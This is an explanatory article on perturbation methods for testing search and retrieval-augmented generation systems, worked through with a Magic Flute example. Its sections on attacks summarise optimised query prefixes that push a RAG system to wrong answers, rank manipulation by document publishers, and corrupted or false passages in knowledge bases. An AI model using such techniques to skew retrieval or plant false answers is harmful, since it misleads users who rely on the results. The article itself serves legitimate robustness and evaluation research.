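# Perturbation methods for testing information retrieval and retrieval-augmented generation systems

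## How search and RAG systems work, and what a perturbation test adds

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a collection that meet a user's need for information. A search engine does this and returns a ranked list. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system adds a large language model, which writes an answer from the top-ranked documents. RAG became common because it lets a model use information newer than its training data and private material such as company files, and because readers can check the answer against the retrieved documents.

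In a perturbation test, the tester makes a controlled change to one input of such a system (the query or the documents), runs the system again, and compares the result with the reference run, the output on the unchanged input. The change can be as small as one character or as large as a whole document. The tester needs no access to the model's weights, so the method also works on commercial systems. *Explicabilité par Perturbations pour les Systèmes RAG* (Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab, 2025) classifies the edits that researchers use by what they change, how they change it, and the size of the text unit.

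### One question through the pipeline

*Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates RAG with the question of what year *The Magic Flute* premiered. The answer is 1791.

Before anyone submits a query, the system's builder takes a collection, such as an encyclopedia of music, splits its long documents into passages of perhaps 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and indexes the passages.

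When the question arrives, the retriever searches the index for candidate passages. A sparse retriever matches words, usually scoring passages with a formula called BM25. A query word adds more to a passage's BM25 score if it is rare in the collection and frequent in the passage. The formula also corrects for passage length, so a perturbation that deletes a sentence containing no query words can raise the score by making the passage shorter. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the passage by the dot product of the two vectors. It can therefore match "first performance" with "premiere" even though they have no words in common.

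Retrieval has to be cheap, because the collection may hold millions of passages. The ranker comes next and handles only the candidates, so it can afford a more accurate method. Typically it is a neural network that processes the query and one passage together and outputs a relevance score. The system keeps the *k* best passages. With *k* = 5, suppose the list looks like this:

| Rank | Passage | Text | Relevant? |
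|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | *The Magic Flute* is an opera by Mozart. It premiered in Vienna on 30 September 1791. | yes |
| 2 | B | Prince Tamino sets out to rescue Pamina, daughter of the Queen of the Night. | no |
| 3 | C | Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto of *The Magic Flute*. He sang Papageno at its first performance in 1791. | yes |
| 4 | D | Mozart's *Don Giovanni* had its premiere in Prague in 1787. | no |
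| 5 | E | Ingmar Bergman filmed *The Magic Flute* for Swedish television. The broadcast went out in 1975. | no |

The system now builds a prompt: the five passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the question itself. Each passage in the prompt is a source. The generator, a language model, produces the answer one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of an answer $x_1 \ldots x_n$ as

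$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p\big(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instruction};\ q;\ x_{<i}\big)$$

where $q$ is the query, $R(q)$ the retrieved passages and $x_{<i}$ the tokens written so far. A tester can edit the passages, the instruction and the query. The model's weights don't appear in the formula, but they shape every probability in it, and a good deal of the difficulty in interpreting RAG scores comes from there.

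Many current systems are less orderly than this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines, where the designer fixes the sequence of steps, from agents, where the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often. In an agent, editing one passage may change the next search as well as the answer, so the passages retrieved in the two runs may differ by more than the edit.

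### Scoring the list and the answer

Before a ranking can be scored, an assessor has to read the query and a passage and record how relevant the passage is. This relevance judgment may be binary, as in the table, or graded, for instance from 0 to 3. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, noted that TREC, the long-running US evaluation series, counted a document as relevant if a single sentence in it bore on the request. Under that rule, deleting one sentence can make a relevant document irrelevant. In question answering, a passage known to contain the evidence for the correct answer is called a gold passage. A and C are both gold passages.

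Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* passages that are relevant. Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages in the collection that appear in the top *k*. If A and C are the only relevant passages in the encyclopedia, the list has a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1 at *k* = 5. At *k* = 1, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2.

Neither measure changes if A and E trade places within the top five. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced, does take order into account. It gives each passage credit for its relevance, reduces the credit further down the list, and divides the total by the best total any ordering could reach. In the form most evaluators now use,

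$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

where $rel_i$ is the judgment for the passage at rank $i$ and IDCG is the DCG of the ideal ordering. For the example, DCG@5 is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1.5. The ideal list has its relevant passages at ranks 1 and 2 and scores 1 + 1/log₂3 ≈ 1.63, so nDCG@5 is 0.92.

Two details can distort a comparison of scores. First, the ideal list draws on every relevant passage in the collection, including those the retriever missed. If the encyclopedia contained a third relevant passage, the same list would score only 0.70. Second, the 2002 paper used a different discount, dividing by log₂*i* from rank 2 onward, which gives 0.82 for the example instead of 0.92. A tester who compares scores before and after an edit has to use the same version of the formula for both.

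The simplest score for answers is exact match, which is the share of answers identical to the correct one. Evaluators usually ignore capital letters and punctuation, but if the correct answer is "1791", "It premiered in 1791" still counts as wrong. Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) point out in *TempPerturb-Eval* that RAG systems often wrap a correct answer in explanation, which unfairly lowers their exact match score. Token F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and gives "It premiered in 1791" a score of 0.4.

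### What an average leaves out

A standard evaluation averages one of these scores over a fixed set of test queries. Arguello's *Batch Evaluation* describes varying the system while holding the queries, the collection and the relevance judgments constant. This is the right way to choose between two systems. A perturbation test instead keeps the system fixed and varies one input, to show two things that the average can't.

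Exact match doesn't measure which input the output depended on. The generator may have taken 1791 from passage A, from passage C, or from its weights, since the date is common in the web text that language models train on. It gets full marks in every case. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose passages held enough information for an answer from questions whose passages did not. The leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of the second group correctly. Some of those correct answers remained even after the researchers set aside every question a model could answer with no passages. The remaining answers probably came from partial evidence combined with memory, or from lucky guesses.

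A citation does not reliably show whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked the question again. In the running example, A and C would now give 1811, and a model that still answered 1791 would be using its memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on the edit as well as on the model. For one model, it rose from 8.2% to 16.3% when the false date was more than a century from the true one instead of a few decades.

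The average also doesn't show whether a small change would have altered the output. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and again 80 after each question loses its question mark. Every output may have stayed the same, or ten correct answers may have become wrong while ten wrong ones became correct. In the second case, at least a fifth of the outputs depend on a question mark, even though the average is unchanged. Retrieval researchers met this problem long before RAG. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) describes a measure by Zighelnic and Kurland that counts the percentage of queries on which a modified query does worse than the original. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the variance of scores between queries as a form of robustness in its own right, because a method can raise the average while lowering the scores of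 some queries.

### One deletion, three purposes

People make the same edits to explain one output, to measure robustness over many inputs, or to find the worst case, as an attacker would. The purpose determines what counts as a success. In the running example, the system might still answer 1791 after we delete only A's second sentence, "It premiered in Vienna on 30 September 1791".

This deletion doesn't explain the answer. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the output, and here the output stayed the same, so the search continues. Suppose deleting any single sentence leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting C's second sentence along with the one already removed changes it to 1975, the year in passage E. Deleting those two sentences is then the explanation.

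*CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for rankings, where success means pushing a document out of the top *k*. The tool tries every deletion of one sentence before any deletion of two, which guarantees that the result is minimal. In one example, a fake news article ranked third for the query "covid outbreak". Removing the two sentences that contained both query words dropped it to 11th, just outside the top ten. The paper demonstrates the tool on examples but doesn't measure how good its explanations are.

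For someone measuring robustness, the unchanged answer is the good result. Passage C still contains the evidence, and a sound system should still find it there. But one question proves very little, so the tester repeats the edit over a whole test set. Liu and colleagues give a definition that fits: a ranker $f$ is δ-robust on a measure $M$ if

$$\big|\,\mathcal{R}_M(f;\mathcal{D},K)-\mathcal{R}_M(f;\mathcal{D}^{*},K)\,\big|\le\delta$$

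where $\mathcal{R}_M$ is the average score over the top $K$ results, $\mathcal{D}$ the original test set, $\mathcal{D}^{*}$ the changed one, and δ the loss the tester is willing to accept. In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou and colleagues removed supporting sentences for 600 questions and ran every condition three times, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Their deletions took away evidence the answer needed, so a lower score there is not automatically a fault in the model.

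The value of a perturbation test depends on its baselines. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of damaged knowledge bases, tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions under 15 conditions and compared the results with two baselines, clean retrieval and no retrieval. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that when the retrieved passages were entirely false, GPT-4o departed from the correct answer it had given without passages in 56.8% of cases. It also did so in 37.8% of cases with clean passages, so only the difference of 19 percentage points can be attributed to the false text.

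An attacker wants a wrong output and doesn't care how many attempts fail. The deletion in A did not produce one, so it fails by this standard too. Deleting both sentences and getting 1975 is a success. If the system had instead replied that the passages do not give the year, the explanation would still hold because the output changed, but the attack would have failed, at least if its aim was a false answer.

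Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, works out this difference in general terms. Explainers and attackers can solve the same problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),y_{des}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the edited one, $f$ the model and $y_{des}$ the output the searcher wants. The first term keeps the edit small, the second brings the output close to the wanted one, and λ balances the two. Because of this overlap, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning, called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben disagrees, and the argument is convincing. A model that is always right still has counterfactual explanations, since some smallest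 change turns one correct output into another, but nobody can attack it, because an attack requires a wrong output and no edit produces one. Unlike an attack, an explanation requires the closest change, whether the new output is right or wrong. Deleting all five passages might also change the answer about *The Magic Flute*, but it would not show which sentences mattered.

Attackers of search engines are also more restricted than testers, because they can usually edit only their own pages. Liu and colleagues describe a market in which content providers try to push their documents up the rankings, traditionally by stuffing them with keywords. The publisher of passage E can't edit A, but can delete "The broadcast went out in 1975" from E, and under BM25 the shorter text may rank higher. If E reaches rank 1, the attack has worked, even though E answers the question no better than before.

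Results obtained for one purpose therefore transfer badly to another. If random deletions lower a system's average score by one point, almost every query may still have a deletion that ruins its answer, because a random sample would rarely include it. An attack that succeeds on 90% of queries after a thousand attempts per query is also poor evidence about ordinary damage to documents, where nobody is choosing the edit. Reports of a success rate should include the number of edits tried and the rule for choosing among them.

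## The taxonomy: what is changed, how, and at what size

Zhou and colleagues first published their taxonomy in French, in a six-page paper for a workshop in Marseille in the summer of 2025. That paper is about how a user can find out why a RAG system gave a particular answer. They then put a revised English table into *TempPerturb-Eval*, a robustness study released in December 2025 and published at the LREC conference in May 2026. They changed the caption from an overview of perturbations for explainable retrieval to a taxonomy of methods for evaluating retrieval and RAG systems, but kept the same eleven methods. Most of the table's oddities come from this, because techniques for explaining a single output, and outright attacks, now appear in a list of robustness tests.

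### The eleven methods

The table classifies each method by target (documents or query), broad category (such as replacement), specific technique, and granularity (the size of the text unit that changes). Granularity affects how much the tester still knows after the edit. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing a relevant document from a ranked list predictably lowers precision, recall and nDCG. If the tester instead replaces a few words in a document, the old relevance judgment may no longer hold, because the assessor judged the original text.

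The eleven methods come from seven works, three of which aim to explain outputs. CREDENCE, the sentence-deleting tool by Rorseth and colleagues, also changes the query by adding words from a chosen document until that document's rank rises past a threshold. RAGE, a 2024 tool from the same group, tests different combinations and orders of the passages in the generator's prompt. *RAG-Ex*, by Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), changes the generator's input one piece at a time and scores each piece by how much the new answer differs from the original.

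The other four works look for an edit that produces a desired result. Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, replace one passage of a document with another to raise the document's rank. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, raise a document's rank by replacing important words with synonyms. Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, change one to five words to lower a relevant document's rank. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, add a short prefix to the question so that the retriever finds a different passage and the generator gives a wrong answer.

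The table below restates the taxonomy with one row for each method and task pair. In the last column, "evaluated" means the work measured results over a set of test items, "demonstrated" means it showed examples, and "mentioned" is the label Zhou and colleagues use.

| Category | Method | Size | Task | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: subset | Removal: delete as few sentences as possible until the document falls below rank *k* | sentence | document ranking | Rorseth and colleagues, CREDENCE | demonstrated |
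| Documents: subset | Removal: leave out one sentence at a time | sentence | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | evaluated |
| Documents: subset | Combination: try different subsets, often random samples of a fixed size | varies | question answering | RAGE | demonstrated |
| Documents: permutation | Source reordering: change the order of the passages | passage | question answering | RAGE | demonstrated |
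| Documents: permutation | Word reordering: shuffle the words within a unit | word | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | mentioned |
| Documents: replacement | Unit replacement: exchange one sentence or passage for another | sentence or passage | document ranking | Goren and colleagues | evaluated |
| Documents: replacement | Entity replacement: put random words in place of names and other nouns | word | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | mentioned |
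| Documents: replacement | Antonym replacement | word | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | mentioned |
| Documents: replacement | Synonym replacement | word | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | listed without a label |
| Documents: replacement | Synonym replacement | word | document ranking | Wu and colleagues | evaluated |
| Documents: injection | Random noise: insert random words in and around a unit | word | question answering | Sudhi and colleagues | mentioned |
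| Documents: injection | Random noise | word | passage ranking | Raval and Verma | evaluated, but misfiled |
| Query: addition | Prefix injection: put a short prefix before the question | token | question answering | Hu and colleagues | evaluated |
| Query: addition | Term augmentation: add words until a chosen document rises | token | document ranking | Rorseth and colleagues, CREDENCE | demonstrated |

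The evidence for leave-one-out is limited. In the French paper, Zhou and colleagues call it one of the few validated ways to explain a RAG answer, but note that its validation covered only 100 question-answer pairs, in English and German. They add that the CREDENCE and RAGE demonstrations lacked rigorous evaluation. *TempPerturb-Eval* describes leave-one-out as the only strategy that anyone has evaluated for RAG question answering, but this overlooks the prefix experiments by Hu and colleagues, which are in the same table.

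An edit marked "mentioned" may still have been tried. The code documentation for *RAG-Ex* lists six edits that users can run: leaving a unit out, inserting random words, replacing entities, reordering, and swapping in antonyms or synonyms. A follow-up paper, *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), reports that leaving one unit out gave the most intuitive explanations of the several strategies examined. The missing label on the synonym row is probably an oversight, since the accompanying text reports an evaluation only of leave-one-out.

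Even the evaluation in the leave-one-out row provides little evidence about robustness. Sudhi and colleagues compared the parts of the input that their tool marked as important with those that users marked, and reached an F1 score of 76.9%. This score measures how well explanations match people's expectations, not how often answers change, and it could penalise a correct explanation. If the generator answered 1791 from memory, a faithful explanation would give passage A little weight, while most users would mark the sentence with the date.

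### Entries that do not match their sources

Raval and Verma are in the wrong category. The table has them inserting random words, but they replace words, and they choose the words with care. The confusion is easy to understand, because the paper speaks of "noise injection" and writes the edited document as

$$\mathbf{d}'=\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{n}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the document and $\mathbf{n}$ a noise vector of the same length. The plus sign adds numbers to the vectors that represent words, which turns some words into others. The document doesn't get longer. A search procedure picks the positions and the new values that lower the ranker's score most. Even the random baseline replaces text: it picks a word at random and substitutes the most similar word in the corpus. The work belongs beside Wu and colleagues, under replacement by words of similar meaning. Once it moves there, the table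 has no evidence at all on how rankers handle inserted random words.

The entry for Goren and colleagues is in the right category, but it is easy to misread as a robustness result. Their program learns which passage to remove from a document and which to insert, aiming to raise the document's rank and keep the text coherent. It takes the new passages from documents that already rank higher for the query. If the new passage serves the query better, a good ranker should move the document up, so a rise in rank counts as a fault in the ranker only if someone has checked that the document became no more relevant.

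A different problem with the prefix row is that its description includes the outcome. Zhou and colleagues define the method as inserting a short prefix that leads to factually incorrect outputs. Hu and colleagues get that effect by optimising the prefix against the embedding model, so that the right passage drops out of the results and a chosen wrong one enters. This requires access to the model's internals. A tester who types "Quick question:" before a query is also adding a prefix, but has no reason to expect the same result.

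Some of the labels for target and size are off too:

- The table files leave-one-out under documents. In their 2025 framework, Sudhi and colleagues split the whole prompt into sentences, and the prompt includes the question and the instruction as well as the passages.
- It gives removal as a sentence-level method. The same framework removes single words from a document to explain why a retriever found it. The French version had called removal "universal" in size, which was vaguer but closer.
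- It lists synonym attacks under document ranking only. Wu and colleagues also tested theirs on passage ranking.
- "Source" means a retrieved passage in one row and, in the rows taken from *RAG-Ex*, whatever unit the tool is editing, usually a sentence.

The experiment in *TempPerturb-Eval* doesn't quite fit the table either. Zhou and colleagues deleted supporting sentences by a fixed rule, without searching for a smallest set. They replaced other sentences with irrelevant ones from the same Wikipedia article. They also hid named entities behind a mask symbol, whereas the table's entity method replaces them with random words. These choices are sensible for a robustness test, and the results provide some evidence on question answering for three methods, which the table doesn't record. The name of a method also doesn't specify a test. "Sentence removal" can mean searching for the two sentences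 a ranking depends on or deleting the last half of the evidence by rule, and their results are not comparable.

The missing dimension is how the tester chooses the edit, which can be by a fixed rule, at random, or by searching for the smallest or most damaging change. Almost every method in the table searches or probes to explain or manipulate the system. Only Raval and Verma present their method as a measure of robustness, and they measure the worst case.

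### What other classifications add

Four other schemes start from what might go wrong in a working system, and each covers cases missing from the table.

The most obvious gap is the misspelled query. The French paper names typing errors as a typical perturbation, yet no row in either version changes individual characters, and both query methods add text without altering what the user typed. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by replacing characters with their keyboard neighbours in 10% or 25% of a query's words, so that "take place" becomes "takr place". It also uses a language model to rewrite each query in a wordier, more formal or more ambiguous form. The rewrites are meant to keep the meaning, but the ambiguous ones may not. For example, changing "rapper" to "artist" widens the question,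 so a different answer could be correct. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly changes a query's characters, words and grammar, and adds irrelevant information.

A more serious gap is that Zhou and colleagues sort edits by the operation on the text, and the same operation can either preserve or change the facts. In passage A of the running example, a tester could replace "premiered" with "opened", or "1791" with "1811". Both are word replacements, but the answer should stay the same after the first. The second makes the passage false, and what a good system should do then depends on what the other passages say.

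*RARE* handles this by judging an edited document on whether its wording still resembles the original and whether it still contains the answer. One of its edits deletes the answer and leaves the surrounding text alone. Another translates the document into a different language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. Zeng and colleagues also specify the right response in each case, which depends on whether the model can answer the question without any documents.

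*RAGStress* divides its four types of corruption by whether they are meant to make a document false. Two types do make it false. Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and contradiction asserts a wrong answer meant to conflict with what the model learned in training. The other two are supposed to make a document less useful without making it untrue. Relevance poisoning replaces the content with filler on the same topic, and numeric typos introduce errors into numbers. Numeric typos don't fit well in this second group. The benchmark puts the typo in a number in the correct answer and leaves the answer's letter (A to D) unchanged, which works for multiple-choice questions, but in open question answering a passage that gives 1719 for 1791 is false.

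*RAGStress* also grades each corruption as subtle, moderate or obvious, which none of the other schemes does in this form. The grades depend on the instructions given to the language model that wrote the corrupted documents, and no human checked that the subtle corruptions are harder to notice.

At the other extreme are edits that should make no difference to the facts. Synonym replacement is the only method in the table with this aim. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, distinguish 13 such edits in a framework called SURE:

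- **Style:** simpler or more complex language.
- **Source:** a paraphrase by a strong language model, or by the same model that will write the answer.
- **Logic:** sentences in random order, in reverse order, or in an order chosen by a language model.
- **Format:** the same text as HTML, Markdown, YAML or JSON.
- **Metadata:** a different date or a different web address.

SURE adds changes to sentence order, which the table lacks between shuffling words and shuffling passages. It also checks its edits, a step the table doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues keep an edited document only if a language model judges that the original and edited versions imply each other. A separate search confirms that the words of the answer are still there. Whether an edit is harmless can still depend on the question. Yang and colleagues concede that a date stamp carries real information when the question is time-sensitive.

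Some perturbations change which documents the system has to work with. *RAGStress* does this for a whole collection. Its index holds 182,546 documents, with one clean and twelve corrupted versions of each item, and a filter controls which versions the retriever can return. *RARE* uses the top three results from several different retrievers, so its perturbation is the ordinary disagreement between them. This partly addresses Zhou and colleagues' concern that artificial edits may not resemble the noise in real use. CREDENCE has a similar feature, which the table omits. It looks for a real document that closely resembles the one under study but ranks outside the top *k*. For the fake news article in its "covid outbreak" example, it found a near copy that lacked both query words.

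The table also covers few additions to documents, since its injection category contains only random words. *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models* (2024) adds chosen words to a document to raise its rank, the reverse of CREDENCE's sentence removal. *CUE-R* (2026) tests a retrieved passage by removing it, replacing it with a passage on the same topic that doesn't support the answer, or adding a second copy. None of the other schemes include duplication, though duplicates are common in company archives and on the web. The table also has no row for inserting a whole irrelevant or false passage, which a tester may want to do.

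Finally, the target column uses "document" both for text edited before indexing and for text edited after retrieval. The first kind of edit can change whether the retriever finds the document, while the second can affect only the generator. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, notes that a RAG failure can start in preprocessing, in retrieval, in the packing of passages into the prompt, or in generation. If a test report gives only "document" as the target, readers can't tell which of these stages the edit could have reached.

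Even so, the taxonomy by Zhou and colleagues remains the most useful starting vocabulary. It covers both rankings and answers, while *RARE*, *RAGStress* and SURE score only answers. It also includes ways of reordering and combining passages that those benchmarks don't treat as edits. A tester who adopts it should also record how each edit affects the truth of the text and how the edit was chosen.

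### From a question to a family of tests

The guide below uses the *Magic Flute* example, in which passages A and C both give the correct year, 1791. It adds edits from the other schemes to the families in the table.

| The tester's question | A suitable edit | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages does this answer depend on? | Leave out each passage in turn, then pairs, because A and C can stand in for each other | Removal |
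| Does the position of the evidence matter? | Move A from the top of the prompt to the middle or the end | Reordering |
| Does the ranker use word order, or only the words? | Shuffle the words inside A | Reordering |
| Does the answer come from the passages or from memory? | Change 1791 to 1811 in both A and C | Replacement |
| Does wording matter when the facts stay the same? | Use synonyms, a paraphrase or a different file format | Replacement |
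| Can the system ignore useless text? | Add a passage about an unrelated opera | Injection |
| What happens when the passages disagree? | Add a passage with a false date and keep A and C | Injection |
| Do people who type or phrase a question differently get the same answer? | Add typos, or make the query wordier or more formal | Changes to the query |
| Which searches would bring this document to the top? | Add the document's distinctive words to the query | Changes to the query |
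| Can someone force a wrong result? | Search for the most damaging edit to an input the attacker controls | Any family, with a search |

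## Choosing where to perturb and stating the expected result

Before making an edit, the tester has to decide where in the pipeline to make it and how a good system should respond. In a ranking test, the tester also has to decide whether the old relevance judgments still apply to the edited text.

### Where the edit goes in

Suppose a tester deletes passage A to see how much the answer about *The Magic Flute* depends on it. If the tester deletes A from the collection, the retriever still returns five passages. B, C, D and E move up one place, and the sixth-best passage, which the generator never saw in the reference run, takes the last place. If that passage contains the date, the answer may stay the same for a reason unrelated to C. If the tester instead deletes A from the retrieved list, the generator receives only four passages. A change in the answer then comes from either the loss of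 A or the shorter prompt, and the tester can separate the two by replacing A with filler text of the same length.

| Entry point | Components that can react |
|---|---|
| Collection, before indexing | Indexing, retriever, ranker and generator |
| Retrieved list | Generator, and the ranker if the edit comes before ranking |
| Prompt | Generator only |
| Query | Retriever, ranker and generator |

The query is a special case because the system uses it twice, once to search and once in the prompt. A tester who puts a typo only in the search copy measures how the typo affects retrieval, while the generator still receives the clean question. Putting the typo in both copies is closer to what a user would experience, but either component could then cause a wrong answer.

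Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, compared edits made before indexing with edits made after retrieval. They used 300 questions from each of five datasets and counted a fault whenever the new answer did not match the expected result. On four of the datasets, only 12–18% of the faults found at either point appeared at both. Cutting passages in half produced one of the widest gaps in fault rates. On one set of financial questions, it caused faults in 14.7% of tests when done before indexing, which changes what the retriever can find, and in 2.0% when done after retrieval.

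Some of the low overlap probably comes from differences in the size of the edits. For example, Kim and colleagues shifted passage boundaries by 128 words before indexing but by only 10 tokens after retrieval. Still, their results are a good reason to test at both points if the budget allows.

Some researchers call editing passages after retrieval less realistic, but it guarantees that the edit reaches the generator. A false sentence added to the collection may never reach the prompt, in which case an unchanged answer is not evidence of how the generator handles false text. Testers who edit the collection should therefore save the retrieved passages from the runs with and without the edit.

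### Why editing a finished ranking does not test the ranker

In the running example, the relevant passages are at ranks 1 and 3. The table shows how nDCG changes when a tester edits the finished list by hand.

| Edit to the list | Ranks of relevant passages | DCG@5 | Ideal DCG@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 3 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 0.92 |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
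| Delete A, but still count it in the ideal ranking | 2 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| Delete A from the ideal ranking too | 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Delete B | 1 and 2 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

The ranker produced one list, and the tester did everything else. Anyone could calculate each new score from the formula without running the system, so neither the fall to 0.69 nor the rise to 1.00 is evidence of how good the ranker is.

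The two scores for deleting A differ only in whether the ideal ranking includes A. If the tester is imitating a retriever that missed A, then A is still in the collection, so the ideal ranking should include it and the score is 0.39. If A is gone from the collection, no ranker could return it, so the ideal ranking should leave it out. The score is then 0.63, as long as the passage that fills the free place in the results is irrelevant.

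Edited lists are still useful as inputs to the generator. A tester can give it lists that score 0.92, 0.69 and 0.39 and measure how its answers change. To test the ranker, the tester has to edit the query or a candidate's text and let the ranker score the candidates again.

### Stating the expected result

The tester should write down the expected result before the run, because it is easy to justify a new output after seeing it. The tester may expect the output to stay the same, change in a stated direction, or become a refusal to answer.

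Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made the first two kinds of expectation standard in language processing with a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same. They swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative, and Google's commercial model changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. In a directional test, the prediction should move in a specified direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to the tweets, the same model rated 34.6% of them as clearly more positive. Neither test required labeled tweets, but a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

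Both kinds of test come from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they can't check whether a single output is correct. As *MeTMaP* (2024) explains, the tester changes a test case by a fixed rule and checks whether the outputs before and after the change have the relation that the rule requires.

Metamorphic testing suits web search because nobody knows the full set of pages a query should return. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Automated functional testing of online search services*, searched Google for "leakless dearer" and got about 59 results. Adding the word "negative" gave about 169. According to Google's help page, the search returned only pages containing all the search terms, so adding a third word should not have increased the count. Rough estimates did not explain the difference, because the last pages of results showed 58 and 165 entries, and 119 of the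 165 were missing from the shorter list.

This violation is easy to interpret because the expected result follows from Google's own documentation. Many expected results are less strict. Xiang (2015), in *On automatic testing of web search engines*, tested seven relations on four search engines with more than 50 million queries. In one of them, the tester swaps two words in a query, compares the top 50 results before and after the swap, and divides the number of results in both lists by the number in either list. A robust engine should score high, but not necessarily perfectly, because word order can affect meaning. Xiang calls unexpected results of this kind anomalies, which developers should investigate but are not necessarily failures.

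*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) extends the technique to look for bias in whole RAG systems, including the retriever, which earlier fairness tests of language models left out. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) uses prompts to help testers find suitable relations for search engines and similar systems.

The next table gives expected results for the *Magic Flute* example when the generator is prompted to answer only from the passages.

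| Family | Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete D, which is irrelevant | Same answer |
| Removal | Delete A | Same answer, because C also gives the date |
| Removal | Delete A and C | Decline to answer |
| Reordering | Move A to the end of the prompt | Same answer |
| Reordering | Shuffle the words inside A | Same score under BM25, which ignores word order; no higher score from a neural ranker |
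| Replacement | Change "premiered" to "opened" in A | Same answer |
| Replacement | Change 1791 to 1811 in A and C | Answer changes to 1811 |
| Injection | Add a passage about an unrelated opera | Same answer |
| Injection | Add a passage with a false date | Report that the sources disagree |
| Query | Misspell "premiered" | Same answer |
| Query | Add distinctive words from C | C ranks no lower than before |

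A test set needs both edits that should change the output and edits that should not. A system that always repeats its first answer passes every invariance test. Kim and colleagues reasonably count a refusal as correct when the edit destroys the evidence and as a fault when the evidence is intact, so a system that refuses every question would pass every test of the first kind.

Expecting a refusal also makes little sense if the model knows the answer from training. Kim and colleagues ran each question ten times with and without documents, and kept only the questions that the model always got wrong without the documents and always got right with them. The *Magic Flute* question would probably not pass this filter.

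The expected result is hardest to state for false information, and the choice greatly affects the results. Kim and colleagues added statements that contradicted the evidence without removing the original evidence. Under their rule, the system passes if it adopts the false statement or acknowledges the conflict. This edit caused the highest fault rate on every dataset, up to 27.6%. In one of these faults, the system repeated its correct answer about a yoga studio despite the new statement. But when a stronger model adopted a false statement about an app, they called that a fault too. Both answers can be faults only if the system is supposed to report the conflict, which their rule doesn't require, so some of the 27.6% may be good behaviour.

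Their comparison with RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for single RAG answers, also needs care. Their method detected wrong answers with an F1 of at least 0.927, against at most 0.570 for RAGAS, but they had kept only questions with a correct reference answer. For edits that preserve the meaning, checking the new answer against the reference run is therefore almost the same as checking it against the truth. They acknowledge this overlap and say that the perfect scores on the four financial datasets were to be expected because the answers are single numbers.

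### Whether the old relevance judgment still holds

After an edit, the tester can keep the old relevance judgment, estimate a new one from text similarity, or get one from a language model or a person.

Keeping the original judgment is safe if the edit only moves whole passages, and usually safe if it only adds a minor typo. For other edits, whether the judgment still holds depends on what it records. If a tester changes A to read "It did not premiere in Vienna on 30 September 1791", an assessor who judges by topic might still call A relevant because it is still about the premiere, but A is no longer a gold passage.

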